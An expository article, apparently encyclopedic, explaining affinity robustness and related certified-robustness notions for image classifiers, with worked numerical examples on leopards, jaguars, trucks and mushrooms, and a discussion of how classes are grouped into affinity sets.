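# Affinity Robustness and Expert-Defined Sets of Similar Classes

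## Background: robustness when every error counts the same

Affinity robustness is a property of classifiers, the machine-learning models that assign an input such as a photograph to one class from a fixed list. Roughly, a classifier has this property at a given photograph if no small change to the pixels can move its answer outside a group of classes that someone declared similar in advance. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) introduced it as a looser form of local robustness, the standard requirement in the field, under which no small change to the input can change the answer. Local robustness grew out of work on attacks, and both properties are described in the vocabulary of that work.

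### Scores, predictions and small changes

A classifier takes a grey-scale picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, each giving the brightness of one pixel. It computes a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. In symbols, a network $f$ maps an input $x$ to logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_m(x)$ for $m$ classes, and the prediction is $F(x) = \arg\max_i f_i(x)$. Most networks then apply softmax, which rescales the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, so that people can read them as probabilities. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so the logits alone determine the prediction.

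The scores also show which other class came close to being predicted. Suppose a photograph scores 7.1 for leopard, 6.8 for jaguar and 0.4 for truck. The classifier predicts leopard, and would still do so if jaguar had also scored 0.4. But a disturbance that shifts each score by a few tenths could give jaguar the highest score, while truck would need a shift many times larger.

Calling a disturbance small requires a way to measure it, and the usual tool is a norm, a rule that gives the size of the difference between two inputs as one number. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three in wide use:

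- $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed.
- $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change in each pixel, add up the squares, take the root.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, however many others changed as well.

The choice of norm affects which changes count as small. Brightening every pixel of a 10,000-pixel image by 0.01, which hardly anybody would notice, has an $L_2$ size of 1 and an $L_\infty$ size of 0.01. Turning one black pixel white also has an $L_2$ size of 1, but its $L_\infty$ size is 1, a hundred times larger. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm matches human judgements of similarity perfectly. Researchers use norms anyway, because a guarantee must specify exactly which changes it covers. The perturbation radius, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change, in a stated norm, that the guarantee covers.

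### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the name "adversarial examples" to inputs altered very slightly so that a model gets them wrong. To find them, they took an image $x$ and a label $l$ chosen by the attacker, and searched for the smallest change $r$, measured in $L_2$, such that the network assigns $x + r$ to $l$ and $x + r$ is still a legal image. In one of their illustrations, changes too faint to see easily lead the network to label every one of several unrelated pictures "ostrich". NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits Battista Biggio and colleagues with an independent discovery in the same year, and traces the idea for simpler models back to work on spam filters in 2004.

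The ostrich attack is targeted, meaning that the attacker picks a particular wrong class and tries to make the model predict it, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Carlini and Wagner note that one way to run an untargeted attack is to target every wrong class in turn and keep the result that needed the smallest change.

A targeted attack is harder to carry out than an untargeted one, because an attacker who can reach any chosen class can also reach some wrong class. For a defender, robustness to untargeted attacks is therefore the stronger guarantee. A model that withstands every untargeted attack also withstands every targeted one, whereas a model that keeps an attacker from reaching "ostrich" may still be made to answer "goose". *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) makes this point about a defence whose inventors had tried to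 show robustness to targeted attacks only. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to such tests, advises evaluators to run both kinds of attack and to state which one they are using. Affinity robustness deliberately gives up some protection against untargeted attacks, so the warning applies to it as well.

### Local robustness

The formal requirement fits on one line. A model $F$ is $\varepsilon$-locally-robust at a point $x$, with respect to a norm $\|\cdot\|$, if for every input $x'$

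$$\|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; F(x) = F(x').$$

This condition requires the model to predict the same class everywhere within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the input. It does not depend on the true label, so a model can be robustly wrong. It also does not depend on the runner-up classes, only on whether the predictions for the original and altered inputs are equal. Changing a prediction from leopard to jaguar therefore violates the condition just as much as changing it from leopard to truck.

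No useful model can satisfy the condition at every point. If a model gives two different answers, there is a boundary between them, and inputs close enough to that boundary fail the condition. Local robustness is therefore a property of a model at a particular input.

### Attacks and certificates

Even a small ball around an image holds far too many images to try one by one. An attack instead searches the ball for a point where the prediction changes. If it finds one, the model is not robust at that image, but if it finds none, a better search might still succeed. Defensive distillation retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one. It looked very strong against existing attacks until Carlini and Wagner designed new ones that defeated it. NIST describes this as a pattern in the field, in which researchers publish a defence and test it against fairly weak attackers, and then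 stronger ones break it.

A certificate is a proof, computed for one input, that no perturbation within the radius changes the prediction, so no future attack within that radius can succeed. Some certificates are weaker and hold only with a stated high probability. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on one family of certifiable networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) distinguish being robust from being certifiable. A network may be very hard to fool even though there is no practical way to prove it. Conversely, an input's exact distance to the boundary of a simple linear classifier is easy to calculate, but that distance may be tiny. They also stress that a certified prediction is stable but may still be wrong.

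Checking robustness exactly is NP-complete for common neural networks, and in practice it is too slow for networks of interesting size when an answer is needed quickly. Certifiers therefore use conservative approximations. They may fail to certify a robust point, but a sound certifier never certifies a point that isn't robust.

A deployed model that cannot certify its prediction can decline to answer, which is called rejection or abstention. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built this into the network as one extra class, written $\bot$, which the network outputs whenever it cannot certify its ordinary prediction.

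A geometric consequence of rejection explains much of the later discontent. Leino and colleagues prove that if a model is locally robust at two images and gives them different labels, the images lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Otherwise, their midpoint would be within $\varepsilon$ of both, and the model would have to give it both labels. So a strip of rejected inputs at least $2\varepsilon$ wide must run between any two neighbouring classes. The same minimum width applies between leopard and jaguar as between leopard and truck, though leopards and jaguars look alike and photographs of them are much more likely to land in the strip between them.

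### Counting over ten images

The usual measure of success is verified-robust accuracy (VRA), the share of test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies as robust at the chosen radius.

| Image | Prediction | Certificate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | correct | yes | count towards VRA |
| 7, a leopard | correct | no, jaguar might overtake | rejected |
| 8, a pedestrian | correct | no, car might overtake | rejected |
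| 9 | wrong | yes | wrong answer, stable |
| 10 | wrong | no | rejected |

Without certificates, the model would get eight out of ten images right, an ordinary accuracy of 80%. With them, it rejects images 7, 8 and 10, so the rejection rate is 30%. The VRA is 60%. These two rates do not add up to 100% because the model is wrong on image 9 and provably stays wrong throughout the ball.

Suppose the eight correct images are now attacked. The attack cannot succeed on the first six, because they are certified. It finds a version of image 7 that the model classifies as a jaguar, and it fails on image 8, so accuracy under attack is 7/10. The true share of images that are both correct and robust lies between VRA (6/10), the lower bound, and accuracy under attack, the upper bound. The two bounds differ only because of image 8, which may be robust or may have survived only because the attack was weak.

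Images 7 and 8 each count as one rejection and lower VRA by one tenth, but most people would not weigh them equally. Many zoo visitors would confuse a leopard with a jaguar, whereas a system that can't reliably tell a pedestrian from a car is probably unsafe to use near a road.

### The complaint about dog breeds

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) raised an early form of this concern in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, while building attacks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The simple attacks they started from were untargeted, meaning they changed the pixels to make the correct class less likely without choosing which class would replace it. That was good enough on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, which has ten quite distinct kinds of object, because any error there is striking. But ImageNet has well over a hundred classes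 of dog, so an untargeted attack could end in what they called "uninteresting misclassifications", such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another.

Their remedy was to choose the destination. The iterative least-likely-class method runs the network on the clean image $X$ and picks the class to which it gives the lowest probability,

$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_y \, p(y \mid X).$$

It then changes every pixel by one brightness level out of 255, in whichever direction makes that class more likely, and clips the result so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$. It repeats this a set number of times. For a well-trained network, the least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack might make the network classify a dog as an aeroplane.

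Kurakin and colleagues addressed this complaint about attacks with a better attack, and left the definition of robustness unchanged. Their method could not have supplied a new definition because it targets only one very different class, and a model that withstands an attack targeting "aeroplane" may still be fooled by one targeting "toaster".

Several groups returned to the problem in 2021. In *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021) objected that existing work on attacks and defences treated all mistakes as equal. They were concerned about harm, since a driving system that mistakes a pedestrian for a car may kill somebody, while one that mistakes a car for a bus probably will not. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) returned to the example of dogs and asked how to distinguish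 an adversarial success from a plausible misclassification. They also asked how to measure similarity between classes if that is the criterion. They considered this question far from trivial and thought the answer might depend on the context of the evaluation.

Leino and Fredrikson gave two reasons for wanting a looser requirement. First, a mistake may be understandable even when an adversary caused it. Their example is a model that mistakes a leopard for a jaguar. Second, the label itself may be arbitrary. Suppose a photograph shows a dog and a cat on the same sofa, and the dataset allows only one label per image. The labeller chose "dog" but could as well have chosen "cat". If an attacker flips the prediction from one to the other, the new prediction is still true of the picture. Strict local robustness nevertheless requires the model to commit firmly to one animal or reject the photograph.

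These reasons do not always support the same conclusion. Both answers are true for the sofa photograph, while one answer for the leopard is false but forgivable. Neither case settles whether the error is harmless, which was the worry of Ma and colleagues. Mistaking a poisonous mushroom for its edible lookalike, for example, is very understandable but can cause serious harm.

Researchers commonly relax accuracy on ImageNet by reporting top-$k$ accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the $k$ highest scores. Leino and Fredrikson observed that robustness was still mostly defined by the single top class, and proposed two relaxations. Relaxed top-K robustness allows the prediction to be a small set of top-ranked classes instead of one, as long as that set stays the same within the radius. Affinity robustness also requires the set to fit inside an affinity set,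 a group of classes fixed in advance among which confusion is tolerable.

They described the change in terms of targeted attacks. Local robustness rules out every wrong class, while affinity robustness rules out only a specified list of them. If leopard and jaguar are in one affinity set, an attacker may be able to make the model confuse the two, but cannot make it classify either as a truck. This is a stricter requirement than resisting attacks aimed at one random or least likely class, because it must hold for every class outside the set at once. The guarantee also depends on a judgement about which classes belong together, which the older definition did not require. Affinity robustness takes that judgement as given, so it leaves open Ozbulak and colleagues' earlier question of how to measure similarity.

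## What affinity robustness requires

Given the affinity sets, affinity robustness depends on how the model ranks the classes near the top, not only on which class comes first. The definition is easiest to follow if we start with that ranking and add the affinity sets last.

### Keeping the top-ranked classes together

The top-$k$ set of an input consists of the $k$ classes with the highest logits. Leino and Fredrikson write $f^k(x)$ for the $k$th-highest logit at $x$ and define

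$$F^k(x) = \{\, j : f_j(x) \ge f^k(x) \,\}.$$

Take again the photograph that scores 7.1 for leopard, 6.8 for jaguar and 0.4 for truck. Its top-1 set is {leopard}, its top-2 set is {leopard, jaguar}, and its top-3 set holds all three classes. Order within a set doesn't matter, so the top-2 set would be the same if the two cats swapped scores. The sets are also nested: each contains all the smaller ones. (Equal logits can make a top-$k$ set larger than $k$. Leino and Fredrikson's proofs avoid this complication by assuming that no two logits are equal.)

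The obvious way to extend local robustness is to require the whole set to stay the same. A model is top-$k$ robust at $x$ if, for every $x'$,

$$\|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; F^k(x) = F^k(x').$$

With $k = 1$ this is local robustness. Suppose that perturbations within the radius can move each logit up or down by as much as 0.5, independently of the others. Jaguar can then overtake leopard, so the photograph fails local robustness. But both cats stay at 6.3 or above while truck stays at 0.9 or below, so the top-2 set never changes and the photograph passes with $k = 2$.

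Moving from $k = 1$ to $k = 2$ does not always loosen the requirement. Consider a second photograph that scores 7.1 for leopard, 3.0 for jaguar and 2.8 for lynx, with the same possible shifts of 0.5. Leopard never drops below 6.6 and neither of the others rises above 3.5, so the photograph is top-1 robust. But lynx can overtake jaguar, which changes the top-2 set from {leopard, jaguar} to {leopard, lynx}, so the photograph is not top-2 robust.

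Leino and Fredrikson point out that a model that is top-1 accurate on an image is also top-2 accurate on it. Top-1 robustness, however, doesn't guarantee top-2 robustness. If a developer required top-2 robustness on every image, the model would have to reject the second photograph because a permitted change could alter its second-ranked class, even though none could alter its top answer.

### Following a single class

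One can get a property that does loosen as $k$ grows by following one class instead of the whole set. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, took this route. Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and derives a certificate from how the votes fall. Their smoothed classifier $g_k$ returns the $k$ classes that the noisy copies are most likely to receive. For any chosen label $l$, their theorem gives a radius $R_l$ such that

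$$l \in g_k(x + \delta) \quad \text{for all } \|\delta\|_2 < R_l.$$

The radius is larger when $l$ has a larger share of the votes and the $k$ other classes with the most votes have smaller shares. A class that stays in first place also stays in the first two, so a larger $k$ never makes the requirement harder to meet. On ImageNet, for perturbations with an $L_2$ size below 0.5, Jia and colleagues certified 46.6% of test images with $k = 1$, 57.8% with $k = 3$ and 62.8% with $k = 5$. By default, they used 100,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance that the sampling would produce a wrong certificate.

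Those percentages depend on the choice of $l$, which Jia and colleagues set to the true label. This works on a test set, but a deployed model has to classify new photographs whose true labels are unknown. Leino and Fredrikson make this their main objection in *Supplementary Material* and consider two ways around it.

One option is to use the predicted class in place of the true one. They reject this because people use top-$k$ predictions precisely when any of the $k$ classes might be right. The other is to compute a radius for every class in the top-$k$ set and keep the smallest. Within that radius, all $k$ classes stay in the top $k$, so the set cannot change. But this is top-$k$ robustness again, and the second leopard photograph fails it.

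The objection applies more to the accuracy figures than to the theorem. The theorem holds for any label, so a deployed system could list three classes and give each its own radius without knowing which class is correct. But it could not use those radii to decide whether an input counts toward the published percentages, because that depends on the true label.

A more important difference for affinity sets is that this kind of certificate guarantees that one class stays in the list but places no condition on the others. Even if leopard provably stays in the top three, an attacker may still be able to put truck and toaster above it.

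Researchers still define top-$k$ certification by the true label. In *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) study patch attacks, in which the attacker may change one region of an image in any way. Their definition requires the true label to remain among the top $k$ whatever the patch contains. They motivate the work partly with an app that identifies medicinal herbs from photographs, where a patch might push a toxic herb to the top of the list. But for any $k$ above 1, guaranteeing that the right herb stays on the list does not prevent the toxic one from ranking first.

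### Letting the size of the set vary

Leino and Fredrikson wanted a property that loosens local robustness, does not depend on the true label, and protects every class in the set. Relaxed top-K robustness achieves this by letting $k$ vary. They describe a point as having this property if it is top-$k$ robust for at least one $k$ from 1 to $K$. Their formula is

$$\|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; \exists\, k \le K : F^k(x) = F^k(x').$$

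Both leopard photographs pass with $K = 2$. The photograph on which jaguar comes close to leopard passes at $k = 2$, and the one with the unsettled runner-up passes at $k = 1$. Any point that passes at one value of $K$ also passes at every larger value. If $K$ equals the total number of classes, every point passes, because the top-$K$ set then contains every class and cannot change. The guarantee is therefore informative only when $K$ is small compared with the number of classes.

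Leino and Fredrikson illustrate the effect with an artificial dataset of points on a plane, drawn from four partly overlapping classes. A network trained for ordinary certified robustness has to reject some of the points where classes meet. A network trained for relaxed top-2 robustness labels the points as accurately as an uncertified network does. Where classes overlap, it guarantees that an attacker cannot move its answer outside a pair of classes, though the attacker may be able to switch it between those two.

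Relaxed top-K robustness limits how many classes the set may contain, but not which ones. Leino and Fredrikson's supplement shows a random sample of guarantees from a network they trained with $K = 5$ on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Many of the sets are sensible, such as {maple tree, oak tree, willow tree}, but the sample also includes {keyboard, snake}, {crab, motorcycle} and {skyscraper, dolphin}. These pairs are small and provably stable, but few people would accept confusing a keyboard with a snake.

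### Bringing in the affinity sets

Affinity robustness limits the contents of the set. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the collection of affinity sets, each of them a set of class labels. Definition 4 of the 2021 paper calls a model affinity robust at $x$ if, for every $x'$ within the radius, there are a number $k$ and an affinity set $S$ in $\mathcal{S}$ such that

$$F^k(x') = F^k(x) \quad \text{and} \quad F^k(x) \subseteq S.$$

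The part before "and" is the condition from relaxed top-K robustness, without an explicit limit on $k$. The part after it requires the top $k$ classes to all belong to one affinity set, which indirectly limits $k$ to the size of that set.

The stable set can be smaller than the affinity set. For example, CIFAR-100 has 20 superclasses of five classes each, one of which is trees. If a model's top two classes for a photograph are oak and maple, and no permitted change to the photograph can bring a third class into the top two, its robust prediction set is {oak, maple}, which is more informative than "some kind of tree". If the top-1 set {oak} is also stable, the model can output "oak" alone.

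The choice of $\mathcal{S}$ determines how much affinity robustness relaxes local robustness. If every class is alone in its affinity set, only $k = 1$ can satisfy the definition, and affinity robustness is the same as local robustness. If one affinity set contains all the classes, every point satisfies the definition, so it guarantees nothing.

Leino and Fredrikson typically assume that each class belongs to at least one affinity set. This assumption makes the definition a relaxation of local robustness, because every locally robust point then passes with $k = 1$. If truck belonged to no set, no photograph that the model classifies as a truck could pass, however stable the prediction, because all its top-$k$ sets would include truck. The definition also allows a class to belong to several affinity sets, and whether it should is a design choice.

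### One value of k for the whole ball

The definition quantifies over the perturbed input $x'$ before $k$ and $S$, so read literally, it allows a different $k$ for each perturbed input. A hypothetical example shows that this changes the property.

Suppose there are three classes, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the affinity sets are $\{a, b\}$ and $\{c\}$. The inputs in the ball correspond to numbers $t$ from $-1$ to 1, with the original input at $t = 0$, and the scores are

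$$a = 1, \qquad b = 0.5 + 0.6t, \qquad c = 0.4 - 0.3t.$$

| $t$ | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ | Score of $c$ | Top-1 set | Top-2 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 1 | $-0.1$ | 0.7 | $\{a\}$ | $\{a, c\}$ |
| 0 (original) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $\{a\}$ | $\{a, b\}$ |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | $\{b\}$ | $\{a, b\}$ |

The top-1 set stays $\{a\}$ while $t$ is below 5/6, where $b$ ties with $a$. The top-2 set is $\{a, b\}$ while $t$ is above $-1/9$, where $b$ ties with $c$. Together these ranges cover the ball, so at every point at least one of the two sets matches the original, and the definition as written holds. But no single $k$ works throughout the ball, because the top-1 set differs from the original at $t = 1$ and the top-2 set differs at $t = -1$. The top-3 set never changes, but it contains $a$, $b$ and $c$, so it fits inside neither affinity set.

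Leino and Fredrikson clearly intended one $k$ for the whole ball. In prose they describe affinity robustness in terms of top-$k$ robustness, which already refers to all the inputs within the radius. The proof in their supplement finds a single number $k^*$ and a single affinity set $S^*$, and shows that $F^{k^*}$ stays the same everywhere in the ball and fits inside $S^*$. In symbols, the choice comes first:

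$$\exists\, k, S \;\; \forall x' : \; \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; F^k(x) = F^k(x') \subseteq S.$$

Their certificates therefore prove more than the printed definition requires, so its loose wording does not invalidate any of them. The formula for relaxed top-K robustness has the same gap, as the same case shows with $K = 2$.

The version with one $k$ is the useful one because it gives the model a definite set to report. In the made-up case, the model could not correctly report either $\{a\}$ or $\{a, b\}$ as the set of top-ranked classes under every permitted change.

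### Predictions that stay inside the set

The attacker in that case still gains very little. The prediction is always $a$ or $b$, so it never leaves the affinity set. This weaker property is set containment: some affinity set contains every prediction within the radius. In symbols,

$$\exists\, S \in \mathcal{S} \;\; \forall x' : \; \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; F(x') \in S.$$

Definition 4 guarantees set containment even when read literally. This is not obvious when affinity sets overlap, because different perturbed inputs might rely on different sets. An example from the supplement, the drone collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, shows how that could cause trouble. ACAS Xu gives one of five steering advisories, ordered from hard left through "clear of conflict", meaning go straight on, to hard right. Leino and Fredrikson make each pair of neighbouring advisories an affinity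 set. Suppose that the advisory for the original input is "clear of conflict", that one small change to the input turns it into "left", and that another turns it into "right". Each change on its own stays within a permitted pair, but together they mean that tiny errors in the sensor readings could steer the drone either way, which the affinity sets were not meant to permit.

The definition rules this out because top-$k$ sets are nested. The change to "left" is allowed only if some top-$k$ set of the original input contains "left" and fits inside a permitted pair, and the same condition applies to "right". If both changes were allowed, one of these two sets would contain the other, so the larger one would include both "left" and "right" and fit inside a permitted pair, but no permitted pair contains both.

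The same argument works in general. Each prediction in the ball belongs to one of the original input's top-$k$ sets, and each top-$k$ set used is contained in some affinity set. The largest of these top-$k$ sets contains all the others, so any affinity set that contains it also contains every prediction in the ball.

Set containment does not guarantee affinity robustness in return. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that cat and dog share an affinity set and truck has its own. Let $s$ be the size of the perturbation as a fraction of the radius, so that $s$ runs from 0 at the original input to 1 at the edge of the ball, and let the scores change in a straight line:

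| Class | Score at $s = 0$ | Score at $s = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 2.4 |
| truck | 2 | 1.5 |
| dog | 1 | 2.5 |

The dog score passes the truck score halfway to the edge, where both are 1.75 and the cat score is still highest at 2.7. It passes the cat score only near the edge, at about $s = 0.95$. The prediction is therefore cat in most of the ball and dog in a thin outer shell, but never truck, so set containment holds.

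Affinity robustness fails, however, even if $k$ can vary. At the edge, the top-1 set has changed from {cat} to {dog}, and the top-2 set from {cat, truck} to {dog, cat}. The top-3 set stays the same, but neither affinity set contains it. The original top-2 set would have been unusable even if it had not changed, because it groups cat with truck.

Set containment requires that, at each point in the ball, at least one class in the affinity set outscores every class outside the set. That class may differ from point to point. Affinity robustness requires a fixed group of classes within the affinity set, each of which outscores every class outside the group at every point in the ball. Dog cannot belong to such a group because it scores below truck at the original input, and cat cannot form one alone because dog outscores it elsewhere in the ball.

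This kind of gap arises only if one class overtakes both the top-ranked class and a class outside the set within a single radius. Leino and Fredrikson do not report how often that happens in their networks.

Set containment is close to an older property called targeted robustness, which Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) defined in *DeepSafe*. A network has this property if it never assigns a particular label to any input in a region. In the paper's example, a car that recognises traffic lights must never mistake green for red or red for green, but mistaking green for yellow may be tolerable. Set containment amounts to targeted robustness against every class outside the affinity set.

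For each target label, Gopinath and colleagues use a solver to determine whether any input in the region gives the target a score at least as high as the region's own label. If no such input exists, the region is safe from that target. In the cat example, with truck as the target, cat's score stays at least 0.9 above truck's throughout the ball, so this check would succeed where affinity robustness fails. The check can also fail when the region is safe because, as Gopinath and colleagues note, a target that outscores the region's label may not have the highest score overall. If dog scored 2.5, truck 2.1 and cat 2.0, the solver would find truck ahead of cat, although the network would classify the input as dog.

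Leino and Fredrikson write that affinity robustness, with neighbouring advisories as affinity sets, can capture the targeted safety that Gopinath and colleagues checked on ACAS Xu. An affinity-robust point is safe in this sense, but a point may also be safe without being affinity robust.

### Containment as robustness of the broader label

If the affinity sets don't overlap and together cover all the classes, set containment for the original model is the same as local robustness for a second classifier, $G$. This classifier runs the original model and replaces the predicted class with the name of its affinity set, so oak and maple both become "tree".

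To prove this, suppose that all predictions in the ball lie in one group. The ball contains the original input, so that group is $G(x)$, and $G$ gives the same answer throughout the ball. Conversely, if $G$ gives the same answer throughout the ball, all the fine-grained predictions there belong to $G(x)$. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses a related idea to label parts of an image, certifying "human" where predictions on noisy copies fluctuate between "rider" and "person".

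The equivalence holds only if $G$ returns the group that contains the winning class. Adding up the probabilities within each group can give a different answer. If a model gives rose 30%, tulip 30% and truck 40%, the winning class is truck, but the flowers total 60%. A superclass classifier built by adding probabilities, or trained separately on broad labels, is a different model from $G$, and robustness proved for either one need not hold for the other.

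Local robustness forces a strip of rejected inputs between neighbouring classes, but affinity robustness requires this strip only between groups. Since $G$ obeys the ordinary definition, two images that satisfy set containment in different groups must lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Within a group there is no minimum distance, so the regions for leopard and jaguar may touch, and a photograph on the border between them can still receive a guarantee if truck scores far enough below both.

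Ma and colleagues define the corresponding attack, which starts from a correctly classified image and succeeds when the new prediction falls outside the true coarse class. Set containment does not depend on the true class, so it can hold for an image that the model misclassified before the attack.

### Stable but wrong

Like local robustness, affinity robustness can hold for inputs that the model misclassifies, such as a photograph of a truck painted with leopard spots. Measuring how useful the guarantees are therefore requires comparing them with the true labels of a test set.

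Leino and Fredrikson use affinity VRA, the counterpart of verified-robust accuracy. It is the share of test inputs whose true class lies in a certified robust prediction set that fits inside an affinity set. The true class must belong to the robust prediction set itself, not just to the surrounding affinity set.

The paper pairs affinity VRA with affinity accuracy, which involves no perturbations. An answer counts as correct if a single affinity set contains the true class and every class that scores above it. If truck scores above jaguar on a photograph of a jaguar, the answer is wrong, even when leopard comes first. Affinity accuracy equals affinity VRA at a radius of zero, where every top-$k$ set is trivially stable, so it is an upper limit on affinity VRA at any larger radius.

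The following made-up test set has six photographs and two affinity sets, {leopard, jaguar} and {truck, bus}. Bus always ranks last. The fourth column lists the certified top-$k$ sets that fit inside an affinity set.

| Photo | True class | Ranking | Certified sets | VRA | Affinity VRA | Affinity accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | leopard | leopard, jaguar, truck | {leopard} and {leopard, jaguar} | yes | yes | yes |
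| 2 | leopard | leopard, jaguar, truck | {leopard, jaguar} | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | jaguar | leopard, jaguar, truck | {leopard, jaguar} | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | jaguar | leopard, jaguar, truck | {leopard} | no | no | yes |
| 5 | leopard | leopard, truck, jaguar | none | no | no | yes |
| 6 | truck | leopard, jaguar, truck | {leopard, jaguar} | no | no | no |

VRA is 1/6, affinity VRA is 3/6 and affinity accuracy is 5/6. The rise from 1/6 to 3/6 comes from photos 2 and 3. The model classifies photo 2 correctly but would have to reject it under local robustness. The relaxation removes that need, so fewer correct answers are rejected. The model gets photo 3 wrong by ranking leopard above jaguar, and the photo counts as a success only because the relaxed measure is more lenient. That is fair if the system shows its user the whole robust prediction set, "leopard or jaguar", but if it shows only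 the top class, the user sees a wrong answer.

Photo 4 gets no credit, even though the affinity set allows confusing a jaguar with a leopard and no permitted change can move the model's prediction away from "leopard". The only certified set is {leopard}, which doesn't contain the true class. The model cannot certify {leopard, jaguar} because truck's score is close enough to jaguar's that truck could take second place. A less strict measure, based on set containment, would require only that every prediction stay in the true class's group. It would count photo 4 and give 4/6.

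For relaxed top-K robustness, Leino and Fredrikson use a similar measure, RTK VRA. When several top-$k$ sets are stable, they take the largest one allowed by $K$ and check whether it contains the true class. In this test set, they would therefore use {leopard, jaguar} for photo 1, even though {leopard} is also stable. They note that VRA and accuracy figures differ slightly in meaning between guarantees, so a higher number under a looser guarantee does not by itself show that a model has improved.

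The wording also differs between the main paper and its supplement. For the ACAS Xu experiment, the supplement describes VRA as the share of points that are "correctly classified and affinity robust", whereas the main paper lists the same result under the definition of affinity VRA. The two descriptions can give different numbers. If "correctly classified" means that the true class comes first, photo 3 no longer counts and the made-up test set scores 2/6. If it means correct under affinity accuracy, photos 3 and 4 both count and the score is 4/6.

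## How the sets are chosen and what shape they take

The definition of affinity robustness works with any collection of affinity sets. Leino and Fredrikson suggest grouping classes that share a superclass in the dataset, sit close together in ImageNet's tree, look alike, or appear in the same picture. These suggestions rest on different reasons for tolerating a mistake, and the reasons sometimes conflict.

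### Meaning, appearance and consequences

People group two classes because they mean similar things, because they look alike, or because mistaking one for the other wouldn't change what someone does. Leopard and jaguar meet all three criteria for a zoo visitor, but other pairs meet only one or two.

| Pair | Similar meaning | Similar look | Same action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edible mushroom and poisonous lookalike | yes | yes | no |
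| Mole and melanoma | yes, both arise from pigment cells | often | no |
| Melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma | partly, both are skin cancers | less often | at first, since both need a doctor |
| Speed limits of 30 and 40 | yes | yes | nearly |
| Speed limits of 30 and 80 | yes | yes | no |
| House numbers 6 and 8 | only as digits | yes | no |

Classes with similar meanings usually look alike. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) examined which classes adversarially trained networks confuse under attack. On CIFAR-10, the networks often confused cats with dogs, and few errors crossed from one superclass to another. In photographs of house numbers, they often confused 6 with 8. These digits have similar shapes, but mistaking one for the other could still send a parcel to the wrong house.

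Wang, Eykholt and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Verifiable Training Using Pairwise Class Similarity*, found the same pattern in a network trained for certified robustness, which labelled dogs as cats 33.53% of the time and as cars 7.48% of the time. They argue that in safety-critical tasks, confusing similar classes probably does less harm than confusing dissimilar ones. A self-driving car that reads a 40 sign as a 30 sign only changes its speed, but one that reads a speed limit sign as a stop sign stops suddenly.

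That works for their example, but not for a slightly different one. A 3 is closer in shape to an 8 than to a 4, so by appearance a 30 speed-limit sign belongs with an 80 sign, but a car that mistakes 30 for 80 near a school is a serious danger. Mushrooms are a harder case, because both meaning and appearance favour putting the deadly death cap and the edible Caesar's mushroom in one affinity set. They belong to the same genus, *Amanita*, and foragers can confuse young specimens. But they should not share a set, because mistaking a death cap for a Caesar's mushroom can be fatal.

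Images of lookalike classes tend to fall in the strip of rejected inputs, so appearance indicates where a relaxation would prevent rejections. Whether the relaxation is acceptable to the user depends on the consequences of confusing the classes. Classes that lead to the same action can safely share a set, though little is gained if they look nothing alike. Lookalike classes that lead to different actions, such as edible and poisonous mushrooms, have to stay apart. The model will then reject many mushroom photographs, as a forager should want. Similar meaning is mostly a proxy for similar appearance and consequences, and its main advantage is that lists of related words already exist.

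Co-occurrence doesn't fit any of these reasons. If a satellite picture shows a highway crossing a pasture, both labels are true of that picture. But an affinity set applies to classes rather than individual pictures, so {highway, pasture} would also cover a picture of a pasture with no road in it, where the answer "highway" is false.

### Groups that come with the data

CIFAR-100 already groups its classes into superclasses, so each image has a fine label and a coarse one. The groups are rough. Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, in *CIFAR-100 (Canadian Institute for Advanced Research)*, concede that "mushrooms aren't really fruit or vegetables", although mushrooms are in that superclass. Krizhevsky's list of classes, published with the images, puts bus in "vehicles 1" and streetcar in "vehicles 2", along with lawn-mower and rocket. If these superclasses are used as affinity sets, a certificate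 may allow an attack to change a prediction from lawn-mower to rocket, but never from bus to streetcar.

ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a dictionary database that links each noun to broader ones. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, use these links to train models that match pictures with text. The branch of the tree that Dong and colleagues draw for felines has three groups at the bottom:

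- domestic cat: Egyptian cat, Persian cat, Siamese cat, tabby, tiger cat
- wildcat: cougar, lynx
- big cat: cheetah, jaguar, leopard, lion, snow leopard, tiger

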